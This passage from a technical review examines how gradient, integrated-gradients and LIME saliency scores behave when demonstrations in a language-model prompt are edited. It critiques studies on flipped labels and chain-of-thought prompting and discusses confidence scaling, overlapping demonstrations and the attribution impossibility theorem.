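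A method's name does not always show whether its scores are signed. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) multiplies the gradient and embedding entry by entry, then combines the products with either a mean or an L2 norm. If a token's products are 0.5 and −0.5, the mean is 0 and the L2 norm is about 0.71. Similarly, the original SmoothGrad averages gradients, so opposite ones cancel, but *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) avoids this by averaging the gradients' norms.

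A third option is to set negative scores to zero. Walker and Ewetz do this and then divide by the total, so that the scores add up to one. They remove negative scores because their method multiplies scores along a chain to trace influence from the prompt through the text the model has already written, and negative numbers make the sign flip back and forth. They tested the choice on 100 questions with Qwen 3 8B by deleting prompt sentences in order of score and measuring the area under the curve of the output's probability, where lower is better. With erasure scores, the area was 0.186 with both steps, 0.212 with negative scores removed but no division, and 0.214 with neither. Without the tracing, all three versions had areas between 0.241 and 0.246. The benefit seems to come almost entirely from more stable chains, and a one-word label like "positive" involves no such chain. In a map of the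 logit gap, removing negative scores would just hide every token that favored the foil.

### The effect of confidence

Comparing an original prompt with an edited one introduces a further difficulty, because the model may be more confident of its answer in one than in the other. Let $q$ be the probability of "positive" when "positive" and "negative" are the only possible answers, and let $d$ be their logit gap. By the chain rule,

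$$\nabla_{x_i} q = q(1-q)\, \nabla_{x_i} d$$

This factor differs between prompts but doesn't affect the ranking of tokens within a prompt. It is 0.25 in a prompt where $q = 0.5$ and about 0.01 in one where $q = 0.99$. If the gradient of the gap with respect to a label has norm 2 in both prompts, the label scores 0.5 in the first and 0.02 in the second. Every other token's score also shrinks about 25-fold. Someone who looked only at the label's score could easily conclude that the model had stopped using the label.

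The error can also go the other way, because flipping labels may well make a model less confident in its answer. If $q$ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the factor rises from about 0.01 to 0.09, and the flipped labels appear about nine times as salient as the original ones even if the gap is no more sensitive to them.

Switching from the probability to its logarithm makes this worse:

| $q$ | Logit gap | Factor for the probability, $q(1-q)$ | Factor for the log-probability, $1-q$ |
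|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Scores based on the log-probability or the loss shrink 50-fold between the first row and the last. A contrastive score that subtracts probabilities does not prevent this, because the gradient of $q - (1-q)$ is $2q(1-q)\nabla d$, which also shrinks as $q$ approaches 1.

With integrated gradients, the total score grows as the model becomes more confident, whereas plain gradients shrink. If the baseline gives a probability of 0.5, the scores add up to $q - 0.5$, which is 0.4 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.49 at $q = 0.99$.

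### Making two prompts comparable

The most direct remedy is to use the logit gap as the output, since its gradient doesn't contain the factor $q(1-q)$. The researcher should subtract the two labels' logits in the same order for both prompts, such as "positive" minus "negative", even if the model answers "positive" to the original prompt and "negative" to the edited one. Using the model's own answer as the target would reverse the sign of every score in the second map.

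The gap does not remove every difference of scale. Attention weights also come from a softmax, which can flatten out inside the model just as the final one does at the output, and an edit may change how flat it is. It therefore helps to compare scores within each prompt before comparing prompts. One way is to turn them into shares:

$$s_i = \frac{|S_i|}{\sum_j |S_j|}$$

Any factor common to all tokens cancels, so with a plain gradient norm the shares are the same whether the output is $q$ or $d$. Absolute values are needed because signed scores can sum to nearly zero. For example, scores of 0.50 and −0.48 total 0.02, which would give the first token a share of 2,500%. Some software already displays scores as percentages of the total, so researchers should check for this before comparing raw numbers.

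A token's share of the total score can fall without any change in its own score if other tokens' scores rise. If a label scores 2 and the rest of the prompt scores 8, the label's share is 20%. If an edit raises the rest to 18, the label's share drops to 10%. Adding text can also lower the share, because every new token contributes to the total. If only the demonstrations are being compared, the query can be left out of the total, so that a higher score for a query word such as "superb" does not reduce their shares.

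Ranks also cancel a common factor and are less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but they discard the sizes of the scores. A label can fall from second place to fifth because four scores are nearly tied, or keep its place while its score drops by half.

The unchanged tokens provide a more informative control. Let $C$ be the mean absolute score of the changed part and $U$ that of the unchanged part. The relative change is

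$$R = \frac{C_{\text{edited}} / C_{\text{original}}}{U_{\text{edited}} / U_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose that flipping the labels lowers their mean score from 0.40 to 0.020 and the review text's mean score from 0.20 to 0.008. The labels keep 5% of their saliency and the reviews keep 4%, so the labels have become 25% more salient relative to the reviews ($0.05 / 0.04 = 1.25$). Liu and colleagues compare the average saliency of the changed tokens before and after each edit, but don't report the same comparison for the unchanged tokens.

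This control can mislead because an unchanged token can take on a different role. The word "gripping" may affect a model's output more when the label beneath it is "negative", because the two conflict. The ratio for the labels would then fall even if the labels affected the output as much as before. Separate figures for the reviews, the repeated format words and the query can reveal such shifts. If scores for the format words and the query fall by about the same factor while scores for the reviews do not, the reviews are a poor control.

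### Estimating the effect of a substitution

Neither the gradient norm nor gradient times input describes the edit that the researcher actually made. Flipping a label moves its embedding from one word to another, and the first-order estimate for that move is

$$f(X_{i \to \text{new}}) - f(X) \approx g_i \cdot (x_i^{\text{new}} - x_i^{\text{old}})$$

where $X_{i \to \text{new}}$ is the prompt after the substitution at position $i$.

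If a label has embedding $(1, 1)$ and its replacement has embedding $(5, 4)$, the difference is $(4, 3)$. A gradient of $(6, -8)$ has an L2 norm of 10, but the predicted effect of the replacement is $6 \times 4 - 8 \times 3 = 0$. The output is highly sensitive to this token, but not in the direction of the replacement. A gradient of $(0.3, 0.4)$ has a norm of only 0.5, but the predicted effect is $1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4$. Gradient times input doesn't match the predicted effect either, as it is −2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

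The estimate comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which attacked text classifiers by looking for the single character change that would most increase the loss. In one news item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classification from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95%. *HotFlip* represents a substitution as a vector with −1 in the old character's place, +1 in the new one's and 0 elsewhere. The dot product of this vector with the gradient estimates the change in loss, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible substitution. For a model with word embeddings, the same calculation gives the formula above.

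The estimate can be poor because replacing one word with another is a large step. In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the replacement token ranked highest by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, and among the ten best 58% of the time. Choosing from a whole vocabulary is harder than predicting the effect of one given flip, but these figures are a reason to distrust small differences.

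More evidence comes from research on models' internal values, such as the output of an attention head. Researchers replace a value with one from another prompt and measure the effect, or estimate the effect from the gradient. For connections between model parts, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated and measured effects were only weakly related ($R^2 = 0.27$), and that the estimates were about twice too large on average. *AtP* (2024) found that the estimates can also be too small, missing important parts altogether when an attention softmax is saturated, because the gradient there is close to zero.

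In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the error on the five parts with the largest true effects. Across 14 combinations of model and task, it was about 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes during the substitution, reduced the error in most cases. In one combination, however, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. Dividing the substitution into smaller steps lowered it to 18%. These experiments changed internal values rather than token embeddings, but there is little reason to expect estimates for embeddings to be more accurate, because an embedding passes through every layer of the model.

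Changing several values at once adds another source of error. In the formula $d = 2a + bc$, if $b$ rises from 1 to 2 and $c$ from 1.5 to 2.5, the gap $d$ grows by $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$. The gradients at the original values predict only $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$, because each is computed with the other variable held fixed. The gradients at the new values predict $2.5 + 2 = 4.5$. The average of the two predictions is 3.5, which is correct here because the formula has no terms above second order. For a real prompt, the average would be only an approximation, but a large difference between the two predictions shows that a linear estimate is unreliable.

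A more thorough version averages the gradient at $m$ points between the old and new embeddings, as *SAGE* (2024) does for internal values:

$$f(X^{\text{new}}) - f(X) \approx \sum_i (x_i^{\text{new}} - x_i^{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f\!\left(X + \tfrac{k}{m}(X^{\text{new}} - X)\right)$$

This method is integrated gradients with the original prompt as the baseline, so it can divide a change in the logit gap among four flipped labels and assign zero to every unchanged token. Measuring the total change takes only one extra forward pass, on the edited prompt. For a handful of edits, running the model is usually better than relying on an estimate.

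### A protocol for changed and unchanged parts

For the film prompt, a comparison could go as follows:

1. Edit the demonstrations without changing the number of tokens, so that every later token keeps its position. Before computing any scores, list which tokens are changed labels, unchanged review text, format words and query.
2. Use the logit gap between "positive" and "negative" as the output for both prompts, whichever answer the model gives. Record the gap and the probability each time.
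3. Compute the scores with the same method, and state how they treat signs and how they combine tokens. If demonstrations differ in length, check whether the sum and the mean lead to the same conclusion.
4. For each query, calculate the relative change $R$ for the labels, using the review text and then the format words as the control. Treat the query as the unit of analysis, because the tokens within one prompt are not independent, and report how many queries show a rise and how many a fall.
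5. Repeat the comparison with an edit that should matter little, such as replacing one actor's name with another in a review. This gives an idea of how much the scores move after any edit at all.
6. Flip one label at a time and measure the change in the gap. Compare it with the first-order estimate, and then flip all four together to see whether the separate effects add up.

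## What happens to saliency when part of a demonstration is changed?

Liu and colleagues compared saliency maps before and after three edits to a prompt much like the film prompt. They took their reviews from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They hand-picked four demonstrations, two for each label, with obvious words of praise or criticism. Each prompt contained either these four demonstrations or a set of eight, followed by one query.

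### Three edits and their effect on accuracy

The first edit flipped all four labels. For the second, GPT-4 replaced the words that conveyed a review's sentiment with neutral ones, and the researchers checked that little else had changed. In the film prompt, "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast" might become "A recent, short film with a large cast", still with the label "positive". Min and colleagues had made a coarser edit, replacing whole inputs with unrelated text. The third edit added a short explanation of why each review had its label, drafted by GPT-4 and shortened by the researchers.

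They measured accuracy on 288 queries with three OpenAI models: the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), text-davinci-002 (which they call InstructGPT), and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Flipping the labels of four demonstrations lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 96% to 73%, and flipping eight lowered it to 17%. That is far below chance, so the model was following the flipped labels on most queries. InstructGPT's accuracy fell less in both cases, to around 60% with eight flipped.

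GPT-2's accuracy changed little when the demonstration labels were flipped, but it was already poor, and with eight demonstrations the model answered "negative" to almost every query. A model that always gives the same answer has the same accuracy whatever the demonstration labels are, so GPT-2's steady accuracy is weak evidence that flipping them had no effect on the model.

Neutral wording and added explanations changed accuracy much less than flipped labels did. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models could judge sentiment from what they had learned in training, and that the task was too easy for explanations to help. They report the effect of neutral wording only for prompts with four demonstrations. In prompts with eight, they had used words of opposite meaning instead and could not afford to rerun the test.

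### How the scores changed

Liu and colleagues made saliency maps only for GPT-2 and InstructGPT, using 20 further queries with four demonstrations each. For GPT-2, they used integrated gradients. They had no access to InstructGPT's weights, so they used LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which removes random words from a text and estimates each word's importance from the changes in the model's output.

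They expected flipped labels to become less salient in GPT-2 and more salient in InstructGPT, because earlier work by Wei and colleagues suggested that only large models follow labels that contradict their training.

| Edit and comparison | GPT-2, integrated gradients | InstructGPT, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Labels: average score after flipping | Lower for 20 of 20 queries (p < 0.001) | Higher for 16 of 20 (p = 0.23) |
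| Sentiment words: original compared with neutral replacement | Original higher for 20 of 20 (p < 0.001) | Original equal or higher for 9 of 20 (p = 0.17) |
| Added explanations: average score of explanation tokens compared with review tokens | Explanation higher for 16 of 20 | Not reported |

In GPT-2, an average of 3.35 of the four labels lost saliency when flipped. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may attend less to a label that does not fit its review. The drop is consistent across queries, but without scores for the unchanged tokens, we can't rule out that some of it comes from a change in the scale of the whole map.

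The InstructGPT result is harder to interpret. If rises and falls were equally likely, 16 or more changes in the same direction would occur in only about 1.2% of sets of 20, yet the t-test gave a p-value of 0.23. The two results can disagree because a t-test compares averages, and a few large falls can offset many small rises. For example, sixteen rises of 0.01 and four falls of 0.03 give an average rise of 0.002. Liu and colleagues also do not state whether the test paired the two scores for each query. An unpaired test would count ordinary differences between queries as noise. Saliency may well have risen slightly in InstructGPT, but their test does not establish it.

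Liu and colleagues take the lower saliency scores of the neutral replacement words as evidence that the models fell back on prior knowledge, which would explain why accuracy held up. However, those lower scores come from GPT-2, while the accuracy to be explained is that of the larger models. InstructGPT's scores show no clear difference between the original words and their replacements.

When explanations were added to the demonstrations, the average review token in GPT-2 had a saliency score about 90% as high as that of the average explanation token. The model was roughly as sensitive to the explanations as to the reviews, but its accuracy did not improve, since a text can affect an answer without making it more accurate.

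### LIME with five neighbors

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out how LIME works. For a text with $d$ distinct words, the software creates $n$ altered versions, known as neighbors. For each one it draws a number between 1 and $d$ at random and removes that many words, so a typical version lacks about half of them. It then runs the model on every version and finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimize

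$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j \left(y_j - \beta^\top z_j\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

Here $y_j$ is the model's output for version $j$, and $z_j$ contains a 1 for each word that remains, a 0 for each removed word, and a constant term. The weight $\pi_j$ is larger for versions with fewer words removed. The penalty $\lambda$, normally 1, keeps the coefficients small. Each word's coefficient is its saliency score.

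LIME uses 5,000 neighbors by default, according to its documentation. Liu and colleagues used five because each neighbor required another request to OpenAI and their budget was limited.

Even the film prompt, whose reviews are short, has about 30 distinct words, so five neighbors would give five equations for 30 unknown scores. The penalty still makes the solution unique, but two words that are present in exactly the same versions get the same coefficient because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Under LIME's sampling rule, each of the 30 words would on average share its pattern of presence and absence with at least three others. "Positive" could easily get the same coefficient as "hours" just because both happened to be in the same versions.

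Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores settle around fixed values when the number of versions, $n$, is large enough. Their guarantee requires $n$ to grow with up to the ninth power of the number of distinct words, $d$. This is a worst-case bound, so the scores may settle with far fewer versions in practice, but five are unlikely to be enough. They also treat the penalty as negligible because $n$ is normally far larger than $d$. With five versions, $n$ is far smaller than $d$, so the penalty pulls the scores strongly toward zero.

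Liu and colleagues kept at most 20 words in each explanation, so every other word has a score of zero. A label's score can jump from zero because the label has entered the top 20, even if its estimated effect has barely changed. They acknowledge that the many zeros may have made their results for neutral wording less clear.

By default, LIME also removes every occurrence of a word at once, and Liu and colleagues do not mention changing this. If they kept the default, the four labels shared two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative", and each score also covered any use of that word elsewhere in the prompt. Flipping the labels of two positive and two negative demonstrations leaves two of each, so the test would have compared removing one pair of labels with removing the other. Integrated gradients, by contrast, scores each label separately.

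### Model size or scoring method?

The contrast between GPT-2 and InstructGPT has at least two possible explanations. The models differ in size and training, and Liu and colleagues scored them with different methods. LIME estimates what a word contributes when about half of the other words are missing, and integrated gradients does not, so the two methods could give opposite results for the same model.

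Scoring GPT-2 with both methods would have been a direct and easy check, since it is a small open model. Liu and colleagues leave such a comparison to future work. Using integrated gradients on both a small and a large model would remove one difference, but might not remove all of the difficulty. Ye and colleagues found that gradient-based scores generally became harder to interpret as models grew, so if the maps change with model size, the change could reflect the method's failings as well as the model's behavior.

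Researchers also disagree about how well integrated gradients works on language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares it with a related score that uses gradients only at the real input. Integrated gradients gave disproportionately high scores to tokens early in the text and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia". The paper attributes this to the artificial inputs along the path from the baseline. Datta, Wang and colleagues report in *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* that the method reliably captures the influence of individual demonstrations. They also report that later demonstrations generally score higher, which agrees with other kinds of evidence.

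A fixed bias toward certain positions should matter little for the flipped labels, because each label stays in the same place. But it could distort the comparison of explanations with reviews, which are in different places in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that flipping labels significantly affects saliency, "though it's more noticeable in larger LLMs", and they kept this wording when they presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop. The wording fits the accuracy results, but the saliency tests suggest the opposite, since only the small model's change was statistically significant. However, a significant result in one model and a non-significant result in another do not show that the two models differ. Testing that would require comparing the two changes directly, but scores from integrated gradients and LIME have no common unit.

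The low p-values for GPT-2 also don't show that the result would hold with other demonstrations. All 20 queries follow the same four demonstrations, so the tests only account for variation between queries. If one of the four reviews had an unusual effect on GPT-2, it could have influenced all 20 maps. Using several sets of demonstrations, in several orders, would have been more informative than adding queries. GPT-2's poor accuracy is a further limitation, because the maps may accurately describe a model that was not really classifying the reviews.

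### Demonstrations with written reasoning

Wu and colleagues added written reasoning to the demonstrations (chain-of-thought prompting) and looked at how this affected the saliency of the query, not of the changed part. Without reasoning, a demonstration about a clichéd film ended with "The answer is negative." With reasoning, that answer came after a sentence identifying "nothing" and "clichés" as negative words. Given such demonstrations, the model tends to write a similar sentence about the query before it answers.

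Their main model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They tested 50 questions from each of four datasets: film reviews, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions about common sense, and puzzles about whether a coin is still heads up after two people flip it or leave it alone. They marked the tokens in each question that they considered relevant, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem, and scored these tokens with gradient times input and the L1 gradient norm, each in an ordinary and a contrastive version.

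Wu and colleagues predicted that reasoning would make the relevant tokens more salient, but the scores were lower on all four datasets and with all four scoring methods. They suggest that the model had to "spread its attention" over a longer text. This may be part of the explanation, but gradients, unlike attention weights, have no fixed total, so a longer prompt doesn't necessarily make them smaller.

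The written reasoning could also explain the lower scores for the question. Once GPT-J has written that the words of a review are positive, it can take its answer from that sentence. A map of the final answer then understates the review's influence, just as a map of "fiction" would understate the influence of earlier text after the model has written "science". In an example from Wu and colleagues, the word "positively" in the model's own reasoning stood out in the gradient-norm maps, which fits this explanation. We would therefore expect lower scores for the question even if the model relied on it as much as before.

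A flattening softmax at the output is a less likely cause, because Wu and colleagues say the output they explained was the answer's logit.

Many of these maps are for wrong answers. Without reasoning, GPT-J classified 25 of the 50 reviews correctly, the same as if it had given every review the same label, since half were positive. With reasoning, it classified 32 correctly. In eight other cases, it picked out suitable words but still gave the wrong label, such as calling the phrase "visually bland" positive. It solved one of 50 math problems without reasoning and two with it.

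### Are steadier scores just smaller scores?

More surprisingly, including reasoning in the demonstrations made the relevant tokens' scores steadier. Wu and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems and coin puzzles while keeping their meaning, and the scores changed less when the demonstrations contained reasoning. They reworded the demonstrations too, so the test covers changes to the whole prompt. In another experiment, they ran five questions from each dataset 20 times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and the scores clustered more tightly with reasoning.

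Scores that are smaller are usually also closer together. Suppose that a token scores 6, 10 and 14 in three runs without reasoning, and 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 with it. The standard deviation falls from 4 to 0.4, a tenfold drop, but in both cases it is 40% of the mean. Multiplying all the scores by a constant $c$ always has this effect:

$$\frac{\text{SD}(cS)}{\text{mean}(cS)} = \frac{c\,\text{SD}(S)}{c\,\text{mean}(S)} = \frac{\text{SD}(S)}{\text{mean}(S)}, \qquad c > 0$$

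To show that the scores had become meaningfully steadier, Wu and colleagues would need a measure like this ratio, computed from the absolute scores so that the mean is not close to zero, but they do not report one. They rely on plots with different scales and treat the narrower range in the plots for prompts with reasoning as further support, although smaller scores would produce a narrower range anyway.

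Their description suggests that scale does not fully explain the smaller difference. They describe the average scores for the original and reworded mathematics problems as nearly constant, even when plotted on the narrower axis. If so, the difference also shrank relative to the scores. The coin puzzles are weaker evidence, because the trend did not hold there for GPT-Neo, one of two smaller models they tested.

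Some of the spread across repeated runs without reasoning may reflect how often the answer changed, rather than any change in how the model processed the question. The text before the answer is usually the same in these runs, which then differ only in whether the model happens to continue with "yes" or "no". When the answer changes, contrastive gradient times input changes sign, so a token that scores 0.3 for "yes" scores −0.3 for "no", although its contrastive gradient norm stays the same.

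With reasoning, GPT-J's text varied from run to run, with between 4 and 13 distinct outputs in 20 runs of a coin puzzle. Tight clusters despite this variety are some evidence of real stability, but they may also mean that the words of the question had little direct effect on the answer once the reasoning was in place.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have repeated either set of saliency comparisons on models of 2025 or 2026. There are newer results on how flipped or wrong labels affect a model's answers. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, drawing the demonstrations at random five times. On SST-2, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was 90.4% accurate with no demonstrations, 92.5% accurate with eight correct ones and 47.4% accurate with eight that had flipped labels. A single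 flipped demonstration lowered the model's accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks. These results broadly agree with the accuracy Liu and colleagues measured in the larger models, but they do not show how salient the labels were.

The closest follow-up is *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026). It tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on tasks they could not solve without demonstrations, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. Making one demonstration follow a different rule from the rest lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still fell when seven correct demonstrations accompanied the wrong one. On the arithmetic task, 81% of the Qwen3-4B answers that changed from right to wrong followed the wrong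 demonstration's rule. The same error lowered accuracy more in some positions than in others, which is another reason not to rely on one fixed set of four demonstrations.

Jiao and colleagues decoded the vectors at intermediate layers into word probabilities, a technique called the logit lens, rather than computing token saliency. Their prompts asked the model to name the rule. When one of the eight demonstrations was wrong, the probability of the correct rule at the last layer shown fell from 0.53 to 0.39, and that of the wrong rule rose from zero to 0.22, even though the other seven supported the correct rule.

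Their tasks may also suit saliency research better than film reviews. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) found that four well-known methods for tracing a response to its context became unfaithful when the model had already learned the same information in training. They studied cybersecurity knowledge, but a model that classifies 90% of reviews correctly without demonstrations is in a similar position. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B belong to the same family and have public weights, so researchers could score both with the same method and separate the effect of size from that of the method. Liu and colleagues could not do this with InstructGPT.

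## Does low saliency on a changed part mean that the model ignored it?

In GPT-2, flipped labels had lower saliency scores than the original ones, but this doesn't show that the model ignored them. Ignoring the labels would mean giving the same answer with different ones, and a gradient only describes what happens when the labels' embeddings move slightly. To conclude that the model ignored them, we would at least also need to check whether its answer changes when the labels do.

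### Four possible results

| Saliency of the changed part | The answer changes after the edit | The answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| High | The answer depends on the changed part, and the map agrees | The output is sensitive to the changed part, but this edit did not push it over to another answer |
| Low | The answer depends on the changed part, and the map missed it | The model may have ignored the changed part, or something else in the prompt may have made up for the edit |

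If changing part of the prompt changes the answer, the answer depends on that part, whatever the saliency map looks like. But the change doesn't show how the model used that part. Flipping one label in the film prompt leaves three reviews marked "negative" and one marked "positive", and a model might switch its answer just because "negative" is now more common. Kossen and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favor labels that appear often near the query. A high saliency score on the flipped label would not show whether the model favored the more common label or learned that praise goes with "negative".

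When the score is high and the answer stays the same, the logit gap usually explains why. Suppose that an edit lowers the gap between "positive" and "negative" from 5 to 3. The odds of "positive" fall by a factor of about seven, but its probability only falls from 0.993 to 0.953, so the edit affects the output without changing the answer. The edit may also have moved the embedding in a direction that has little effect on the output, which the gradient norm can't show.

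Saturation can give a changed part a low score even when the answer changes. In an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a single input raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at its real value is only 0.034.

Language models can behave like this too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gave a recurrent language model ten words and scaled their embeddings from zero to full size. The score of the predicted next word typically leveled off before the embeddings reached full size, so the gradients at the real input were tiny. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found that gradient times input gave every symbol a score of zero once a recurrent network was almost completely saturated, while integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores. Using the logit gap as the output avoids saturation in the final softmax, but not inside the model.

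Integrated gradients can fail as well if the edit takes the model somewhere the path never went. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses a function that stays at zero until the sum of two inputs exceeds 2:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At $(0, 0)$ both gradients are zero. If the path from the baseline also stays in the flat region, both integrated-gradients scores are zero too. But moving the inputs to $(1.5, 1.5)$ raises the output to 1. A flipped label could cross such a threshold, and any score computed from the original prompt and a neutral baseline could fail to reflect it.

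The remaining case, a low score with an unchanged answer, looks most like the model ignoring the changed part. Before discussing it, it helps to establish what the score is low compared with.

### What the unchanged text contributes

As Min and colleagues argued, the unchanged text in a prompt conveys the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. A model that uses the prompt well should often be sensitive to all three. Researchers sometimes judge a label's score by comparing it with the scores of the text around it. If "Review", "Sentiment" and the words of the reviews all score higher than the labels, the model isn't necessarily relying on the wrong things.

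*Watch and Learn* (Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such text can matter in a model that reads both images and text. The study gave Qwen3-VL-8B demonstrations that each paired an image with an answer. On two tasks, the model was 78.3% accurate when the prompt included a question, such as what results from the blue number and the red number, and 44.8% accurate when the prompt instead gave a general instruction to look at the demonstrations. The question was the same for every demonstration, so it would be unchanged text in a comparison that edited only the images or the answers, yet high saliency on it would be appropriate.

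Contrastive saliency reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The word "Sentiment" may help the model work out which property of the review to report, and that affects the gap between the labels. Part of a prompt can therefore score lower than the rest without being ignored. The useful comparison is between the same tokens in different prompts, or between the labels and text that plainly should not matter.

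### Two demonstrations that teach the same rule

Let $a$ be 1 if one demonstration is present and 0 if it is absent, let $b$ do the same for another, and suppose that either is enough to teach the model a rule:

$$f = 1 - (1-a)(1-b)$$

The output is 1 if at least one demonstration is present and 0 if both are missing. Its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 1 - a$$

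With both demonstrations in the prompt, $a = b = 1$, so both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Removing only one demonstration leaves $f$ at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

The first and third film reviews could overlap in this way. A researcher who blanked out each one separately could find a low saliency score and an unchanged answer both times, and wrongly conclude that the model ignored both reviews. Checking the gradient against single removals wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both methods fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, the gradients are zero and setting either input to zero doesn't change the output.

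Integrated gradients does better here. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$, so each demonstration gets

$$\text{IG}_a = \text{IG}_b = \int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\, d\alpha = 0.5$$

and the two scores add up to the whole change in the output. The shares shrink, however, as more demonstrations teach the same rule. With $n$ of them, the derivative along the path is $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ and each share is $1/n$. In a prompt with 32 interchangeable demonstrations, each would score about 0.03, which could easily look negligible. It makes more sense to add up the scores of all the demonstrations that teach the rule before deciding whether they are low.

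A method can credit both of two overlapping demonstrations without having detected the overlap. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which was enough to produce the output. Extremal Perturbation, which in this test amounted to finding one sufficient patch, tended to credit only one. Most of the other methods credited both, but at least one also credited a patch that had no effect on the output. A saliency map of overlapping demonstrations therefore needs an irrelevant demonstration for comparison.

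One number per demonstration can't describe an overlap, which is part of the difficulty. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) add features to an empty input and compare the change in the output with the sum of the added features' scores. In the example above, adding $a$, $b$ or both raises the output by 1. If $a$ and $b$ score 1 each, the predicted change for both is 2, which is too high by 1. If they score 0.5 each, the prediction for both is correct, but the prediction for each alone is too low by 0.5. No pair of scores brings the total error across the three cases below 1. Keeping both scores at 1 and adding a score of −1 for the pair makes all three predictions correct. You, Qu and colleagues prove that separate scores must produce errors for certain functions with overlapping terms, and that scores for suitable groups of features can avoid them.

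Something similar happens inside transformers. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Donald Ye (2026) studied models that reverse or sort sequences. Some components had high gradient scores, but removing them one at a time did little damage. Removing them together did 14 times the damage expected from the single removals. These components were parts of the model rather than parts of a prompt, but the same explanation might apply to demonstrations that have high scores and no visible effect.

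A demonstration may also overlap with what the model already knows. If $b$ stands for the model's ability to tell from "superb" that the query is positive, the equation is the same, but there is no demonstration to remove. The labels might be enough to produce the answer on their own and still make no visible difference. To test this, the researcher needs queries that the model can't answer without the labels.

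### What the impossibility theorem rules out

One might hope that a sufficiently careful method would make such extra tests unnecessary. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, prove that a large family of methods can't offer this guarantee. They treat reading a score as a test between two hypotheses, for example that the output responds to a feature near the current input and that it does not. The test's sensitivity is the chance of detecting a response that exists, and its specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. For the least favorable models,

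$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which sum to 1. Always answering "ignored" gives the same sum, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of the scores for those two models. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of models, in which models that behave the same way near one input can still behave very differently elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

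A single input is enough to see why the scores carry so little information about nearby behavior. Take a baseline of 0 and a real input of 2, and compare

$$f(x) = x(2 - x), \qquad g(x) = 0$$

Both functions are 0 at both ends of the path, so integrated gradients gives the input a score of zero in both cases, even though $f$ has a slope of −2 at the real input and $g$ doesn't depend on the input at all. You can't tell the two functions apart from this score. Completeness requires the score to equal the total change along the path, but it puts almost no constraint on how the function behaves near the end.

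The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, which it was designed to measure, but flipping a label is not a small change. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so integrated gradients may still perform better than chance on a particular trained model. The theorem rules out a guarantee based on the method alone, but it is compatible with Datta and colleagues' finding that integrated gradients captured the influence of demonstrations well in the models they tested.

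The theorem doesn't rule out a simpler approach, which is to run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough such runs can settle questions that complete and linear scores can't. Here, that means changing the demonstrations and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

### Testing the behavior directly

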